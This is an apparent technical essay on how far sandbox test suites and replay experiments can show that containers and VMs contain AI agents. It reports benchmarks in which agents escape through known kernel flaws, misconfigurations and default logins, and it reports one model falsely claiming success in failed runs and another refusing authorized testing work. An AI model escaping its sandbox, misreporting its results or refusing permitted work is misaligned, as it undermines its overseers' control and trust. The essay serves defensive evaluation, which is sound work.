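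The formula has proper uses in sandbox testing. If an attack depends on a race and succeeds in only 1% of runs on a vulnerable machine, a tester needs 299 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. If all 299 fail, the result supports the claim that this attack succeeds less than 1% of the time on this machine, but it doesn't support any claim about other attacks.

The formula also applies to repeated runs of an AI agent if the runs are independent and the claim is limited to that agent, task and sandbox. All 200 break-out probes that gilesknap collected from 20 agents were finally scored as blocked. If every probe counts separately, the limit is 1.5%. If each agent's ten probes were variations on one idea, there were about 20 independent attempts, and the limit is 14%.

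### What a pass changes

A Bayesian calculation is more informative here, because the team has to write down what it believed before the test. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, favor this approach when no events have occurred. They think it "better to be candid than conservative" and warn that a 95% limit chosen out of caution can backfire when used in a later decision.

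The following numbers are invented to illustrate the method. Suppose 30% of deployments like this one have a misconfiguration on the suite's list, and the suite catches 90% of those and wrongly passes the other 10%. Suppose also that 20% of deployments have a flaw that isn't on the list, and that these flaws are equally common whether or not the deployment has a listed misconfiguration.

Out of 1,000 deployments, 300 have the listed misconfiguration. The suite catches 270 of them and passes the other 30, along with the 700 that don't have it. Of the 730 deployments that pass, 30, or about 4%, have the misconfiguration. The unlisted flaw is present in 146 of the 730, or 20%, the same share as before testing.

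| Chance that the deployment has | Before the suite | After a pass |
|---|---|---|
| A listed misconfiguration | 30% | 4% |
| An unlisted flaw | 20% | 20% |
| At least one of the two | 44% | 23% |

On these assumptions, a pass roughly halves the chance of an opening. Even a perfect suite, with no false passes, would lower the total only to 20%. Running the same suite again wouldn't help. Someone who treated the second pass as independent evidence would lower the 4% to 0.4%, but the 30 deployments that wrongly passed the first time would most likely pass again for the same reason.

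The 20% stays the same after a pass only because the example makes the two kinds of problem independent. In practice, a careless operator may produce both. Suppose 120 of the 300 misconfigured deployments also have an unlisted flaw, as do 80 of the other 700, which keeps the overall rate at 20%. Of the 730 deployments that pass, 92 have an unlisted flaw, or about 13%. The rate falls because a pass is evidence that the operator is careful. The reduction would shrink or disappear if the team had adjusted its settings specifically to pass the suite, and it wouldn't apply to a zero-day in a kernel that careful and careless operators both use.

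The final figure depends on the starting figures. A team can measure its suite's catch rate by planting weaknesses and counting how many the suite finds. The chance of an unlisted flaw is much harder to estimate, and it has the most effect on the final figure.

### Estimating what the suite missed

Fault seeding is one way software engineers estimate how many faults remain after testing. They plant a known number of faults and count how many the tests find. If the tests find 18 of 20 planted faults (90%) and also 9 real ones, this suggests that there are 10 real faults in all, one of them not yet found. The method assumes that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones.

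A fixed suite can't meet that assumption for unlisted flaws. Planting listed weaknesses measures only the catch rate, and planting a weakness that no test covers would show only that no test covers it. When a suite passes, it has found no real faults, so the estimate of how many remain is zero divided by 0.9, which is zero no matter how many unlisted flaws the sandbox has.

Capture-recapture comes from ecology, where researchers mark the animals they catch and count how many turn up in a second catch. Suppose two reviewers search the same sandbox, one finding 12 flaws and the other 10, with 4 in common. The second reviewer found a third of the first one's flaws. If the 10 flaws are also a third of all the flaws, there are 30 in total. The two reviewers found 18 different flaws between them, so 12 would remain. This works only if the reviewers search independently, every flaw is about equally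 easy to find, and the set of flaws stays the same.

If both searches are runs of the same fixed suite, the overlap is complete and the method implies that no escapes remain to be found. If both runs pass, there are no escapes to count. Using two different suites would be better, but if both draw on the same public CVE records, they will miss some of the same escapes, making the overlap too large and the estimate of what remains too low.

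There may be no meaningful total to estimate. Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, argues that the supply of undiscovered vulnerabilities is effectively unlimited. He relies on Rice's theorem, which shows that no general procedure can decide non-trivial questions about what programs do. The theorem alone doesn't establish his conclusion, because it only rules out a single procedure that works for all programs. People can still prove things about a particular small program, as seL4's developers did. His practical advice still seems sound for something as large as the Linux kernel. He recommends distributing patches quickly and building systems that can withstand a flaw, while continuing to reduce flaws through good engineering.

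The most careful estimates of residual risk come from fuzzing, in which a program feeds large numbers of generated inputs to the software under test. In *STADS* (2018), Böhme compares fuzzing to a biologist trapping insects. Each kind of program behavior is a species, and the tester estimates the probability that the next input will reveal a new one. A newly triggered vulnerability would count as a new species, so this probability is an upper bound on the chance that the next input finds a vulnerability. In one fuzzing campaign, the bound had fallen to about 2 in 100 million after 100 hours.

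This partly answers Dijkstra, because it turns a lack of findings into a number with a clear meaning. But the number applies only to the next input. At 1,000 inputs a second, a rate of 2 in 100 million would still produce between one and two new species a day, although most would presumably be harmless. The estimate also depends on the fuzzer. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes a phone app flaw that appears only when the battery is low. A fuzzer that can't simulate a low battery will never find it, so the estimate covers only attackers with a similar fuzzer. Böhme's later paper adds that years of fuzzing missed a one-line bug in Suricata, an intrusion detection system, which someone eventually found by reading the code.

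A fixed suite generates no new attacks from which to estimate a discovery rate. Once all its tests have run, the chance that the next one will reveal something new is zero. Böhme's formula would then make the absence of bugs certain, which shows only that the formula doesn't apply to a fixed suite.

### How much testing a strong claim needs

Even a team that could draw realistic escape attempts at random would need an impractical number of them to support a strong claim. Engineers of safety-critical systems met this problem decades ago. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) observed that the required reliability is often near or beyond the limit of what anyone can achieve, and more often beyond what anyone can demonstrate. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they recalled that requirements of less than one failure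 in a billion hours had prompted the 1993 paper.

By the rule of three, supporting that figure with 95% confidence takes about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. One machine would need about 340,000 years, and a thousand machines would need 340. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing but recognizes the difficulty of demonstrating very high reliability that way. Littlewood writes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be justified scientifically.

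Sandbox requirements are usually less extreme, but showing that a sandbox meets them can still take many runs. To claim that an agent escapes in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs, a team would need about 30,000 independent runs without an escape, on tasks representative of its real work. Switching to a new model or kernel would require new runs, unless the team had good reason to think the change didn't matter. The agent may also actively look for weak points, a problem most safety engineers don't face.

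### Two layers that fail together

Multiplying the rates at which two isolation layers let attacks through gives the rate for the whole sandbox only if the layers fail independently. If each layer lets through 10% of attacks and an attacker has to get past both, independence means that 1% get through. Dijkstra used similar arithmetic with probabilities of correctness instead of failure. If each of N program components is correct with probability p, he wrote, the whole program is correct with a probability of something like p^N. His calculation also requires the components to fail independently.

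Layers often don't fail independently. If each of two layers misses 10% of attacks, the share that beats both could be anything from 0% to 10%. Suppose that 5% of attacks exploit a kernel flaw that disables both layers at once, and that the layers otherwise fail independently. About 5.3% of attacks then get through, roughly five times the 1% obtained by multiplying the two rates. Namespaces and system-call filters are exposed to this problem because the same kernel enforces both.

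Layers built from separate code, such as gVisor's Sentry and the Linux kernel beneath it, are less likely to fail together. But they still can if some attacks are harder to stop than others. Suppose a fifth of attacks are skilled, and each layer stops every ordinary attack but independently misses half of the skilled ones. Each layer then misses 10% of all attacks, and 5% get past both, rather than the 1% that multiplying the two miss rates would predict. Both layers will also let through an attack that uses a permitted service, because the operator has configured them to allow it.

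Passed tests on the whole sandbox don't show how independent its layers are. If the outer layer stops every attack, the inner layer is never tested. Disabling one layer at a time shows which attacks get past the other, and the attacks to worry about are those that get past each layer on its own. This measures how much the layers' weaknesses overlap only for attacks in the suite, so it won't reveal a shared flaw that nobody has published.

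### A smaller claim

Even with all of these limits, a known-escape suite can support the more modest claim that "these 18 attacks fail on this build with these settings". Anyone with the same build can rerun the tests, and one successful escape would refute the claim. This is close to Herley's own suggestion that a security claim becomes falsifiable once it states the conditions under which the evidence would count against it. In *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, Hillel Wayne makes a similar point about Dijkstra's remark, which is that tests do prove the absence of bugs for the inputs they cover.

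Showing only that a sandbox blocks the known escapes in a suite is still useful, because published attacks are the easiest for an attacker to obtain. Spring quotes the security writer Bruce Schneier, who thinks that vulnerabilities are plentiful but unevenly distributed, so removing the easy ones improves security a great deal. A suite helps remove them, and rerunning it takes little effort once the test system exists.

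A suite should be easy to rerun because the claim it supports goes out of date. According to *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025), all security claims have a lifetime, since each concerns a particular system and model of the attacker. The claim from a known-escape suite expires when the kernel is updated or a setting changes, and a new claim requires a new run. A newly published escape doesn't make the old claim false, but it leaves the suite's list of escapes incomplete.

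Böhme proposes a way to make progress through a series of such claims: find evidence against a system's security, fix both the system and the method that missed the flaw, and repeat. He argues that every security tool misses some flaws, but each missed flaw shows where the tool needs improvement. For a sandbox, that means patching the hole and adding a test for it to the suite. Because the procedure starts with a search for new evidence, a team that only reruns its existing tests skips the first step.

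## Experiments that replay known escapes against isolation layers

A blocked attack is more informative if the same attack has succeeded against a slightly different sandbox. In replay experiments, researchers look for such contrasts by keeping the attacks fixed and changing the boundary, for example by withholding a privilege or putting the container inside a VM. There are fewer of these experiments than one might expect, and in the two most recent ones a company tested a product it sells.

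### Eighty-eight exploits in default containers

Surveys still repeat figures from the oldest of these studies. Lin, Lei and colleagues (2018), in *A Measurement Study on Linux Container Security*, took the 100 newest Linux exploits in each of four categories of Exploit-DB, a public archive. They kept 223 that might work against containers, then dropped 41 that failed on ordinary Linux, along with near-duplicates of the rest, which left 88. With Docker's default settings, 50 of the 88 (57%) still worked.

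The 57% includes attacks that break into a container rather than out of it. For attacks on web applications, servers and libraries, Lin and colleagues put the vulnerable program inside the container and attacked it from outside. All 31 remote-control exploits were of this kind. The figure is therefore easy to misread as an escape rate. *From Hypervisor to Container* (2026), a survey of cloud security, describes it as the share of common vulnerabilities that "can breach containers with default settings".

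| What the exploit achieves | Worked on ordinary Linux | Still worked with Docker |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks sensitive information | 6 | 5 |
| Gives remote control | 31 | 31 |
| Denies service | 15 | 11 |
| Escalates privileges | 37 | 4 |
| All exploits (one appears in two rows) | 88 | 50 |

The privilege-escalation row is the closest to a count of escapes, because a process that gains full administrator powers over the shared kernel can switch off the container's restrictions. Only 4 of the 37 exploits in that row still worked, and all four attacked the kernel. This result is probably close to Docker's best at the time, because when an exploit ran on several Linux versions, the researchers picked the one that supported more security mechanisms.

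The paper also reports which defenses stopped the other 33. Namespaces and control groups, the mechanisms most closely associated with containers, blocked 8 of the 37. Capabilities, system-call filters and mandatory access control (system-wide rules that ordinary users can't override) blocked 32, including 7 of those 8.

By default, Docker withholds the capability to administer the network, which some programs need. When the researchers granted it, seven more privilege-escalation exploits worked, raising the total from 4 to 11. This is probably the most useful result for a team configuring a sandbox. Docker also set no processor or memory limits by default, and adding them blocked five more denial-of-service attacks.

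When two defenses apply to the same exploit, both may be necessary, or either may be enough. Stopping one group of exploits that tampered with protected system files required both strict namespaces and strict capabilities, and loosening either one could let the attack through. Another exploit had to mount a file system. The system-call filter and the access-control rules could each block the mount, so the exploit worked only when both allowed it. A table of blocked attacks would show two defenses against an exploit in either case, but only in the second case does one defense back up the other.

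### Escapes through the container runtime

Container runtimes, the programs that start and manage containers, have flaws of their own. In *Towards Improving Container Security by Preventing Runtime Escapes* (2021), Reeves, Tian and colleagues examined 59 CVEs in 11 runtimes and found public exploits for 28. Thirteen of those led to escapes, and nine exploits covered all thirteen. In each of the nine, a host resource, such as an open file or a control socket, had become reachable from inside the container.

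The researchers then applied one defense, the user namespace, which makes the administrator inside a container an ordinary user on the host. It stopped seven of the nine exploits, usually because the host refused access to the exposed component. In the two that still worked, a program running as the host's administrator relied on objects that the container controlled, and lowering the container's privileges did not change what that program could do.

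Even this small sample includes an escape from a VM-based product. One of the seven blocked exploits targeted Kata Containers, a runtime that puts each container in a lightweight VM, and used a directory deliberately shared between the container and the host.

The "seven of nine" figure applies only to flaws with public exploits. Reeves and colleagues point out that attackers may keep other exploits private, and that software makers sometimes ask researchers not to publish theirs. The user namespace might do better or worse against these unpublished exploits.

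Little has replaced these two sets of figures. Haq, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) assembled 51 real vulnerabilities in *A Comprehensive Analysis and Evaluation of Docker Container Attack and Defense Mechanisms*, but used them to evaluate tools that detect attacks by spotting unusual behavior in containers. In September 2026, *From Hypervisor to Container* still reported the figures from 2018 and 2021.

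### Three reasons an exploit fails

Anyone who replays exploits has to find out why the failed ones failed. The isolation layer may remove the weakness, as Docker does when it withholds a capability the attack requires. The sandbox may lack a feature the attack depends on, such as a particular device or runtime. The exploit may also not fit the system, because its author wrote it for another kernel version or expected a file in a different place. The first two causes are evidence about the sandbox, but the third is not, because an attacker can repair the exploit and try again.

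A well-scored suite gives each of these reasons a different verdict. The test counts as a block by the intended control if the weakness was removed, as not applicable if a feature is missing, and as inconclusive if the code doesn't fit. If Lin and colleagues had skipped their runs on ordinary Linux, they could have credited Docker with stopping up to 41 exploits that didn't work anyway. Some of those failed because the old vulnerable program was no longer available, and others because the published code didn't run properly.

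A failed escape is weaker evidence of security when the sandbox lacks the feature the escape targets than when the weakness has been removed, because the feature may be added later. If an operator adds a graphics processor to a sandbox, every graphics-driver test becomes relevant again.

Lin and colleagues noticed that the 11 successful privilege-escalation exploits all used the same kernel function to obtain administrator powers. They added fewer than ten lines to the kernel to refuse such requests from containers, and all 11 exploits then failed. The underlying kernel flaws remained, and the researchers acknowledge that an attacker might get the same powers by a different route. The change does block this route, but 11 out of 11 overstates its effectiveness because the researchers designed it around the same exploits they tested it on.

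Running an exploit on the same machine with the isolation layer switched off, as a positive control, can reveal code that is incompatible with that machine. The most convincing check is to have a skilled person or an AI agent spend some time adapting a blocked exploit, but this is expensive and replay studies rarely report it.

### SandboxEval and the Dyff framework

*SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025) contains 51 tests for systems that run code produced by language models. It tests the environment, unlike the similarly named agent benchmarks SandboxBench and SandboxEscapeBench. Each test tries an ordinary action that a sandbox might be expected to forbid, such as reading environment variables or sending an email, and none exploits a CVE. The suite therefore covers misconfigurations and egress.

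The team ran the tests on Dyff, an AI assessment framework from its own institute. Dyff ran untrusted code under gVisor as an ordinary user, with resource limits and a network policy that blocked nearly all traffic.

| Test category | Tests | Result on Dyff |
|---|---|---|
| System information | 10 | 7 kinds open; sensors, other users and their processes denied |
| Directories | 6 | Open |
| File ownership, permissions and attributes | 3 | Open |
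| Changes to files and folders | 17 | Files readable in 7 top-level directories, writable in 2 |
| External communication | 8 | Denied |
| Dangerous operations | 7 | Denied |

Rabin and colleagues concluded that most of the information exposed in the open results offered little help in escaping. Code could list the root directory, for example, but it was the container's own root directory. The environment variables were more worrying because they included keys and network addresses, so the team reviewed whether the code needed them. After the tests listed two writable directories, the team also checked that neither led to the host. Someone might have found these things by reading the configuration, but the tests showed what the running code could see.

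The denied results are harder to interpret. SandboxEval records "Denied" when a test hits a permission error, but also when it doesn't return the expected outcome, so a missing library or a bug could count as a successful defense. On a research laptop, the external-communication tests and an attempt to force a shutdown succeeded, so at least those tests could work. But the laptop had none of Dyff's protections, so the comparison can't establish which of them blocked the tests. The network policy is the obvious explanation for the blocked connections, and it could have blocked them without gVisor.

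For safety, the team also replaced some risky actions with substitutes. If code had permission to change a file, the test recorded the permission but left the file unchanged. The team says these substitutes indicate risk but don't show for certain what the real action would do. Using substitutes is a sensible precaution on a system in use, but a team with a disposable machine could get better evidence by running the real actions.

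The paper's abstract also says that the suite "accurately describes limitations placed on an LLM operating under instructions to generate malicious code". This result would be important because it would connect a fixed list of tests to what a hostile model can do, but the paper doesn't compare the two. The team asked three versions of Code Llama, a small coding model, to write ten programs for each scenario. On average, 16% of the output was valid Python as written, and 40% was valid after the team removed explanatory text.

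Every scenario had at least one valid program, and the team ran the valid ones on Dyff. Most were unusable because they had missing imports or placeholder values, and the team postponed further work on them. Failures like these come from the code, so they provide no evidence about Dyff's defenses. A stronger model would probably have written working programs for most of the 51 scenarios, which might have made the comparison worthwhile.

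### Edera's count of zero escapes

Edera's *Container Escape Benchmark* reports the widest replay against a VM-based product. Edera sells "zones", lightweight VMs that look like containers to the software managing them. The company ran the 18 scenarios of SandboxEscapeBench, which Marchand and colleagues based on known exploits, against its own product on a live cluster and announced zero escapes.

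Its detailed results list 16 scenarios as blocked, one as mitigated and one as successful. In the successful one, the configuration mounted the host's file system inside the zone, so code there could read and change host files. Edera attributes this to the operator and counts zero escapes for deployments without such mounts. The attribution is reasonable, since no boundary can protect files that someone has deliberately placed inside it. But the benchmark is partly meant to test misconfigurations of this kind, so the result is one escape in 18 scenarios.

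Edera ran only 14 of the scenarios. It judged the other four from its product's design, because they need a kernel version or a runtime component that the product doesn't have. Two scenarios in the benchmark exploit runc, the usual program for starting containers, which Edera doesn't use. Some kernel scenarios need a much older kernel than the one Edera supplies. The absence of runc is a property of Edera's product, but an ordinary container on a patched host would also resist the old kernel flaws.

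Other scenarios had little chance of working even if someone ran them. One needs the container engine's control socket, which doesn't exist on an Edera machine. The four orchestration scenarios concern the software that manages containers across a cluster. Edera lists them all as blocked but doesn't explain how. The explanation matters because a separate kernel wouldn't by itself stop code from misusing excessive permissions over the cluster's network.

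The post lists all 18 scenarios as exploitable on Docker but doesn't report running them there as positive controls. It also predicts that language models' escape rate would fall from about 50% to zero. The 50% comes from a capability test of agents, whereas Edera appears to have tried the known techniques itself, so the two numbers measure different things.

The strongest evidence in the post comes from a test in which Edera gave a zone every privilege it could. The attack techniques then worked, but they changed settings in the zone's own kernel and did not affect the host. Because the tester could see both that the attack succeeded and where its effects ended, a broken script can't explain the result.

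Edera could do the same with the old kernel flaws, because its product lets an operator choose a kernel for each workload. A tester could put a vulnerable kernel in a zone, confirm that the exploit takes it over, and check whether the host is affected. Edera argues that the hypervisor would contain the damage. That is likely, but the post doesn't report the experiment.

### Two attacks on three configurations

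Red Hat's *Why your AI agent needs two sandboxes* (2026) covers only two attacks but is better designed. Red Hat ran the same container image in three configurations. The first used Kata Containers, the basis of a Red Hat product. The second used OpenShell, an NVIDIA sandbox that restricts network traffic, file access and system calls but shares the host's kernel. The third ran OpenShell inside Kata.

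One attack sent the contents of environment variables, which can include passwords and keys, to a server the testers controlled. The other used a published kernel flaw, CVE-2026-31431, to alter a file that other containers read. Red Hat ran both as fixed commands, without asking a model to carry them out, because it wanted to know what would happen if an attacker had already manipulated the agent.

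| Attack | Kata only | OpenShell only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send secrets to a forbidden server | Succeeded | Blocked | Blocked |
| Alter a file that other containers read | Blocked | Succeeded | Blocked |

Each attack succeeded in at least one configuration, so the table includes a positive control for each. The testers also verified the results from outside the attacked container. For the network attack, they checked the receiving server's log. For the kernel attack, they started a fresh container from the same image on the same machine and read the file there. They cleared cached data between runs so that an earlier change couldn't look like a new escape.

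The reason for the network result is clear, because OpenShell's proxy returned a message that its policy forbade the request. The kernel result is less clear. Under Kata, the exploit failed before it changed anything, even inside the VM. According to Red Hat, Kata's file system doesn't give the VM access to the host's cached file data, so the exploit had no valid target.

The exploit's failure is evidence about Kata, since the feature's absence is part of its design. But it doesn't show whether the hypervisor can contain a compromised kernel. Red Hat argues that the VM would have contained the damage even if the exploit had worked inside it. That argument is reasonable, but the attack failed too early to test it.

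Red Hat labels the successful kernel attack "host compromised". In the test, one container changed what another container reads. This is a serious escape, but it isn't the same as running code on the host.

### The missing independent replays

No independent team appears to have published a systematic replay of known escapes against gVisor, Kata or Firecracker. SandboxEval ran under gVisor but didn't try published escapes, and Edera and Red Hat each tested technology they sell. The 2026 survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* counts only six papers on escape and adversarial benchmarks. Of the three it describes in detail, two test agents and the third is SandboxEval.

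In *Security-Performance Trade-offs of Kubernetes Container Runtimes*, Viktorsson, Klein and Tordsson (2020) compared isolation layers without running attacks. They counted the layers of indirection between a program and the host. Ordinary runc containers had one for each of six requirements, Kata had two for each, and gVisor had two for all but resource management. They also measured speed and found runc up to five times faster. Their count relies on the layers failing independently, which may not be true.

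Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, compared five products and deliberately left out replay, arguing that it tests one exploit instead of a class of bugs and that sandboxes with a different design would pass most of the tests trivially. Instead, they checked whether code running in each product could reach each of 14 features associated with past exploits. It could reach 5 in gVisor, 7 in a Firecracker product, 11 in an ordinary container and 12 in another microVM product.

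Counting reachable features covers more potential attacks than running a handful of exploits, but the counts for a microVM and a container aren't directly comparable. In a microVM, many of those features belong to the VM's own kernel, and an attacker who takes over that kernel still has to get past the hypervisor. The microVM with 12 reachable features therefore isn't necessarily a weaker boundary than the container with 11. Andronchik and Lokhmakov warn that reaching a feature is different from exploiting it, and they don't combine their measurements into an overall ranking.

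The objection to replay is right about trivial passes, such as those in Edera's runc scenarios. It is less persuasive against replays that vary one setting at a time. Granting a single capability let through seven more of the 2018 exploits, and adding OpenShell to Kata stopped a data leak that Kata alone had allowed. A team can act on such results even if the exploits aren't representative of others, because the results show what a specific control adds against a class of attack.

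Researchers could make replay equally useful for VM-based sandboxes by exploiting past flaws in hypervisors, simulated devices and shared directories, first on versions that still contain the flaws and then on the same versions with one protection added.

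## Experiments in which AI agents attempt known escapes

A fixed script that replays a known exploit can fail because a file is missing or the kernel is slightly different, and it can't correct either problem. An AI agent can rewrite the exploit, try again, or look for another way out. Tests in which agents attempt known escapes measure the agent's capability, but they also help interpret a suite's results by showing how likely an agent is to find and use a weakness that the suite would have caught.

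### Eighteen containers and a flag

The main experiment is SandboxEscapeBench, which Marchand and colleagues at the University of Oxford and UK AISI released in March 2026. It has 18 scenarios, each a container with a deliberate weakness. Four scenarios involve orchestration, eight the container runtime and its settings, and six the kernel. Ten of the 18 rely on flaws with CVE numbers from 2016 to 2024, and the other eight on misconfigurations such as excess privileges.

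Each container runs inside a VM, which acts as the host. A file in the VM holds a secret string, called a flag, and a run counts as a success only if the agent submits that exact string. The agent gets a shell, usually with administrator rights inside the container. The researchers tell the agent to escape and give it the flag's location, but they don't tell it which weakness they planted. They describe the work as authorized security research, and nobody monitors the agent or tries to stop it.

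The exact match matters because some agents gave unreliable accounts of their own runs. DeepSeek-R1 wrongly claimed success in 87% of the runs it failed, and it submitted an average of 21 wrong flags per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 submitted no wrong flags.

For every scenario, the researchers also wrote a script that carries out the escape. As a positive control, they ran the benchmark with the model given that script, which confirmed that the scenario was solvable and that the scoring worked.

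One security expert rated the scenarios for difficulty from 1 to 5. Level 1 covers obvious misconfigurations that a professional with escape experience could exploit in under ten minutes, and level 5 covers kernel and runtime exploits that would take one to two hours. Two more experts then rated the scenarios independently. Each pair of experts gave the same rating to only 9 to 11 of the 18 scenarios, although most disagreements were by a single level.

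### Results at 2.5 million tokens

Nine models each attempted every scenario five times, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per run. At levels 1 and 2, GPT-5, Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 escaped in every completed run. At level 3, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 each escaped 40% of the time, and the paper's main text reports no successes at levels 4 and 5. According to UK AISI, every successful escape used a previously disclosed vulnerability.

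GPT-5 succeeded in all five runs of a scenario based on Dirty Pipe, a kernel flaw from 2022, and Opus 4.5 succeeded in four of five. Help Net Security's news article *Breaking out* (2026) wrongly reported that no model had solved the kernel-level exploits, which made the agents sound weaker than they were.

Some of the low scores probably reflect refusals more than inability. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 27% of runs, about half as often as the older GPT-5. In 92% of its failed runs, it stopped before using up its tokens, and nearly half of all its runs contained language refusing the task. Marchand and colleagues suggest that a training update may have damaged its skills as an agent, though in their appendix they also attribute many of the affected GPT models' failures to such refusals. A team that used GPT-5.2 to test a sandbox could easily mistake these refusals for evidence that the sandbox is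 secure.

### Saturation after two months

Within two months of publication, the researchers tested newer models with up to 100 million tokens per run. Claude Mythos Preview solved every scenario at least once. The researchers called the public benchmark saturated, meaning that the best models now do too well on it for their scores to show how capable they are.

The table gives the share of runs in which each model escaped, as reported in the paper's appendix. The times are estimates of how long a human professional would take.

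| Level | Scenarios | Human time | GPT-5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Under 10 minutes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 3 | 10–30 minutes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 7 | 30 minutes–2 hours | 41% | 41% | 69% | 86% |
| 4 | 2 | 30–60 minutes | 0% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| 5 | 3 | 1–2 hours | 0% | 14% | 33% | 87% |
| All | 18 | | 49% | 52% | 66% | 84% |

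The detailed results account for the paper's three different overall figures for Opus 4.5: 49%, 52% and 56%. Opus 4.5 escaped in 44 runs, which is 49% of the 90 runs planned and 52% of the 84 that the appendix appears to count. The paper describes 56% as a share of runs, but it matches the share of scenarios that Opus 4.5 solved at least once, 10 of 18. From Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview, the share of scenarios solved at least once rose from 56% to 100%, and the share of runs that ended in escape rose from about 50% to 84%.

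The 44 successes also include two at level 5, so the main text's claim of none at that level seems to be a slip.

Some of the improvement may come from the newer models' token budget, which was 40 times as large. But the budget can't explain all of it, because Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 had the same 100 million tokens as Mythos Preview, and none of them solved either level 4 scenario.

Oddly, Mythos Preview did much better at level 5 than at level 4. One of the other experts had rated both level 4 scenarios at level 3, so they may not be especially hard for a person. Human ratings therefore seem a poor guide to which escapes an agent will manage, and a team shouldn't leave a weakness open just because an expert thinks it is hard to exploit.

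### What a failed run rules out

Across the benchmark, each tenfold increase in the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount. Marchand and colleagues warn that this pattern holds for the scenarios taken together and may not hold for a single weakness, which an agent might never exploit at one budget but usually exploit at a somewhat larger one. They therefore advise against ruling out a vulnerability just because every run at a given budget failed.

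In one scenario, successful runs all used a similar number of tokens, which suggests that the agent needs to do a minimum amount of work to escape. Shorter runs might fail there no matter how many are tried. In another scenario, successful runs varied widely in length, so several short attempts could work better than one long one. A team that uses an agent to test its sandbox before a real task should therefore allow at least as many tokens and retries in the test as the agent will have in the task. This is probably affordable, since many of the original runs cost around $1.

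Five runs per scenario also leave a lot of uncertainty. If an agent fails all five, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is still about 45%, calculated with the formula behind the rule of three.

Pooling the runs of different models would make the limit look tighter, but the result can be badly misleading. One scenario uses Dirty COW, a kernel flaw from 2016. Twelve of the models in the appendix attempted it in 56 runs, and all failed. From those runs, the formula would put the upper limit on the success rate at about 5%. Mythos Preview then succeeded in three of five runs. The earlier failures came from different agents, so they couldn't support a limit on what a new one would do.

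### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

An agent has to find the weakness before it can exploit it. To separate these two steps, the researchers gave GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 a hint that named the type of vulnerability or its CVE number.

With fewer than 100,000 tokens, the hints helped both models a great deal, so finding the weakness was probably the main obstacle early in a run. With larger budgets, hints roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success rate on the hard scenarios but made little difference to GPT-5. The simplest explanation is that GPT-5 found most weaknesses by itself given enough time but failed to exploit the difficult ones. Marchand and colleagues hypothesize instead that GPT-5 learned useful things about the system while searching, and that a hint made it narrow the search too soon. An experiment with two models can't establish which explanation is right.

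A sandbox's defenders are safer assuming that hiding a weakness will mostly delay an agent. An agent can also pick up unintended hints, such as a kernel version number that matches a published advisory. In one run, Opus 4.5 identified the kernel version and checked whether a well-known flaw applied to it.

If a scripted attack succeeds in a boundary test, the weakness exists on the team's machine, and the hint experiment suggests that the agent might then need little more to escape.

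### Four ways out that nobody planned

While developing the benchmark, the researchers found that models had escaped by four routes other than the planted weaknesses. Two used default login details for the software that ran the VMs. One model guessed a standard password, and another recalled that a default private key was public. The other two routes used a different flaw in the same kernel, because a version old enough to have the flaw the researchers wanted also had others.

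Opus 4.5 found one of the kernel routes, using Dirty COW to escape from a scenario designed around another flaw. Yet it failed all five of its scored runs in the scenario designed around Dirty COW. Presumably, differences between the two containers made the flaw easier to use in the first. This is another reason not to infer much from an agent's failure to use a flaw in one particular setup.

Security specialists had built these environments, chosen their weaknesses and tested them with reference solutions, yet they still misjudged which escape routes were open. UK AISI similarly concluded that container setups can easily have gaps even when security-conscious teams design them.

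None of the four routes required a zero-day, however. A suite with a check for default logins would probably have found two of them, and running the Dirty COW test in every environment with an old kernel could have found a third. Running only the tests that seem relevant is a mistake, because a team that checks an old machine only for the flaw it has in mind can miss an easier flaw of the same age.

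An agent that took an unintended route still returned the right flag, so checking the flag couldn't expose these routes. The researchers found them by reading transcripts of successful runs, then closed them by changing logins, removing a kernel feature and withdrawing a privilege.

### Runs that ended in a crash

In the longer runs, agents sometimes crashed the sandbox while trying to exploit it and could then do nothing more, a problem the original experiment hadn't exposed. An automated scan found signs of a crash in all 14 of Mythos Preview's failed runs, 20 of Opus 4.6's 31, 19 of GPT-5.4 Pro's 30, and 15 of GPT-5.5's 32.

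The scan found 75 crashes. Most affected only the container or the software managing it, but 18 made the whole VM unresponsive, typically after a kernel exploit. Half of Mythos Preview's crashes happened in the two level 4 scenarios, which explains its low score there.

Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failed escape because, they argue, a crash in a real deployment would attract attention and end the agent's ability to act. This is a reasonable rule for measuring successful escapes, but it depends on someone noticing the crash. An evaluation system that automatically replaced crashed sandboxes could give the agent another chance without anyone investigating why the first one crashed.

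In a boundary test, a crash should count as inconclusive. The crashes in those 14 runs should not reassure an operator that the boundary stopped Mythos Preview, because the attack did enough damage to disable the system. On a shared host, a crash of the whole machine would also interrupt everyone else's work.

Mythos Preview escaped in all 76 of its runs without crashes, so leaving out the crashed runs would raise its success rate to 100%. But the remaining runs aren't a fair sample, because the agent's own actions caused the crashes and they were more common in some scenarios than in others. The crashes also make it hard to tell whether success rates on harder scenarios leveled off because the agents had reached the limit of their ability or because they kept breaking the sandbox.

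### SandboxBench and the missing kernel files

Inspect Evals' SandboxBench requires the agent to write a file on the host as proof of escape, whereas SandboxEscapeBench requires it to read one. SandboxBench also covers network filters and planted credentials.

SandboxBench would therefore score an agent as contained if it could read every file on the host but not change any. Reading alone could be a serious escape on a machine that stores credentials. A team using the benchmark on its own sandbox may also want to plant a secret on the host to test whether the agent can read it.

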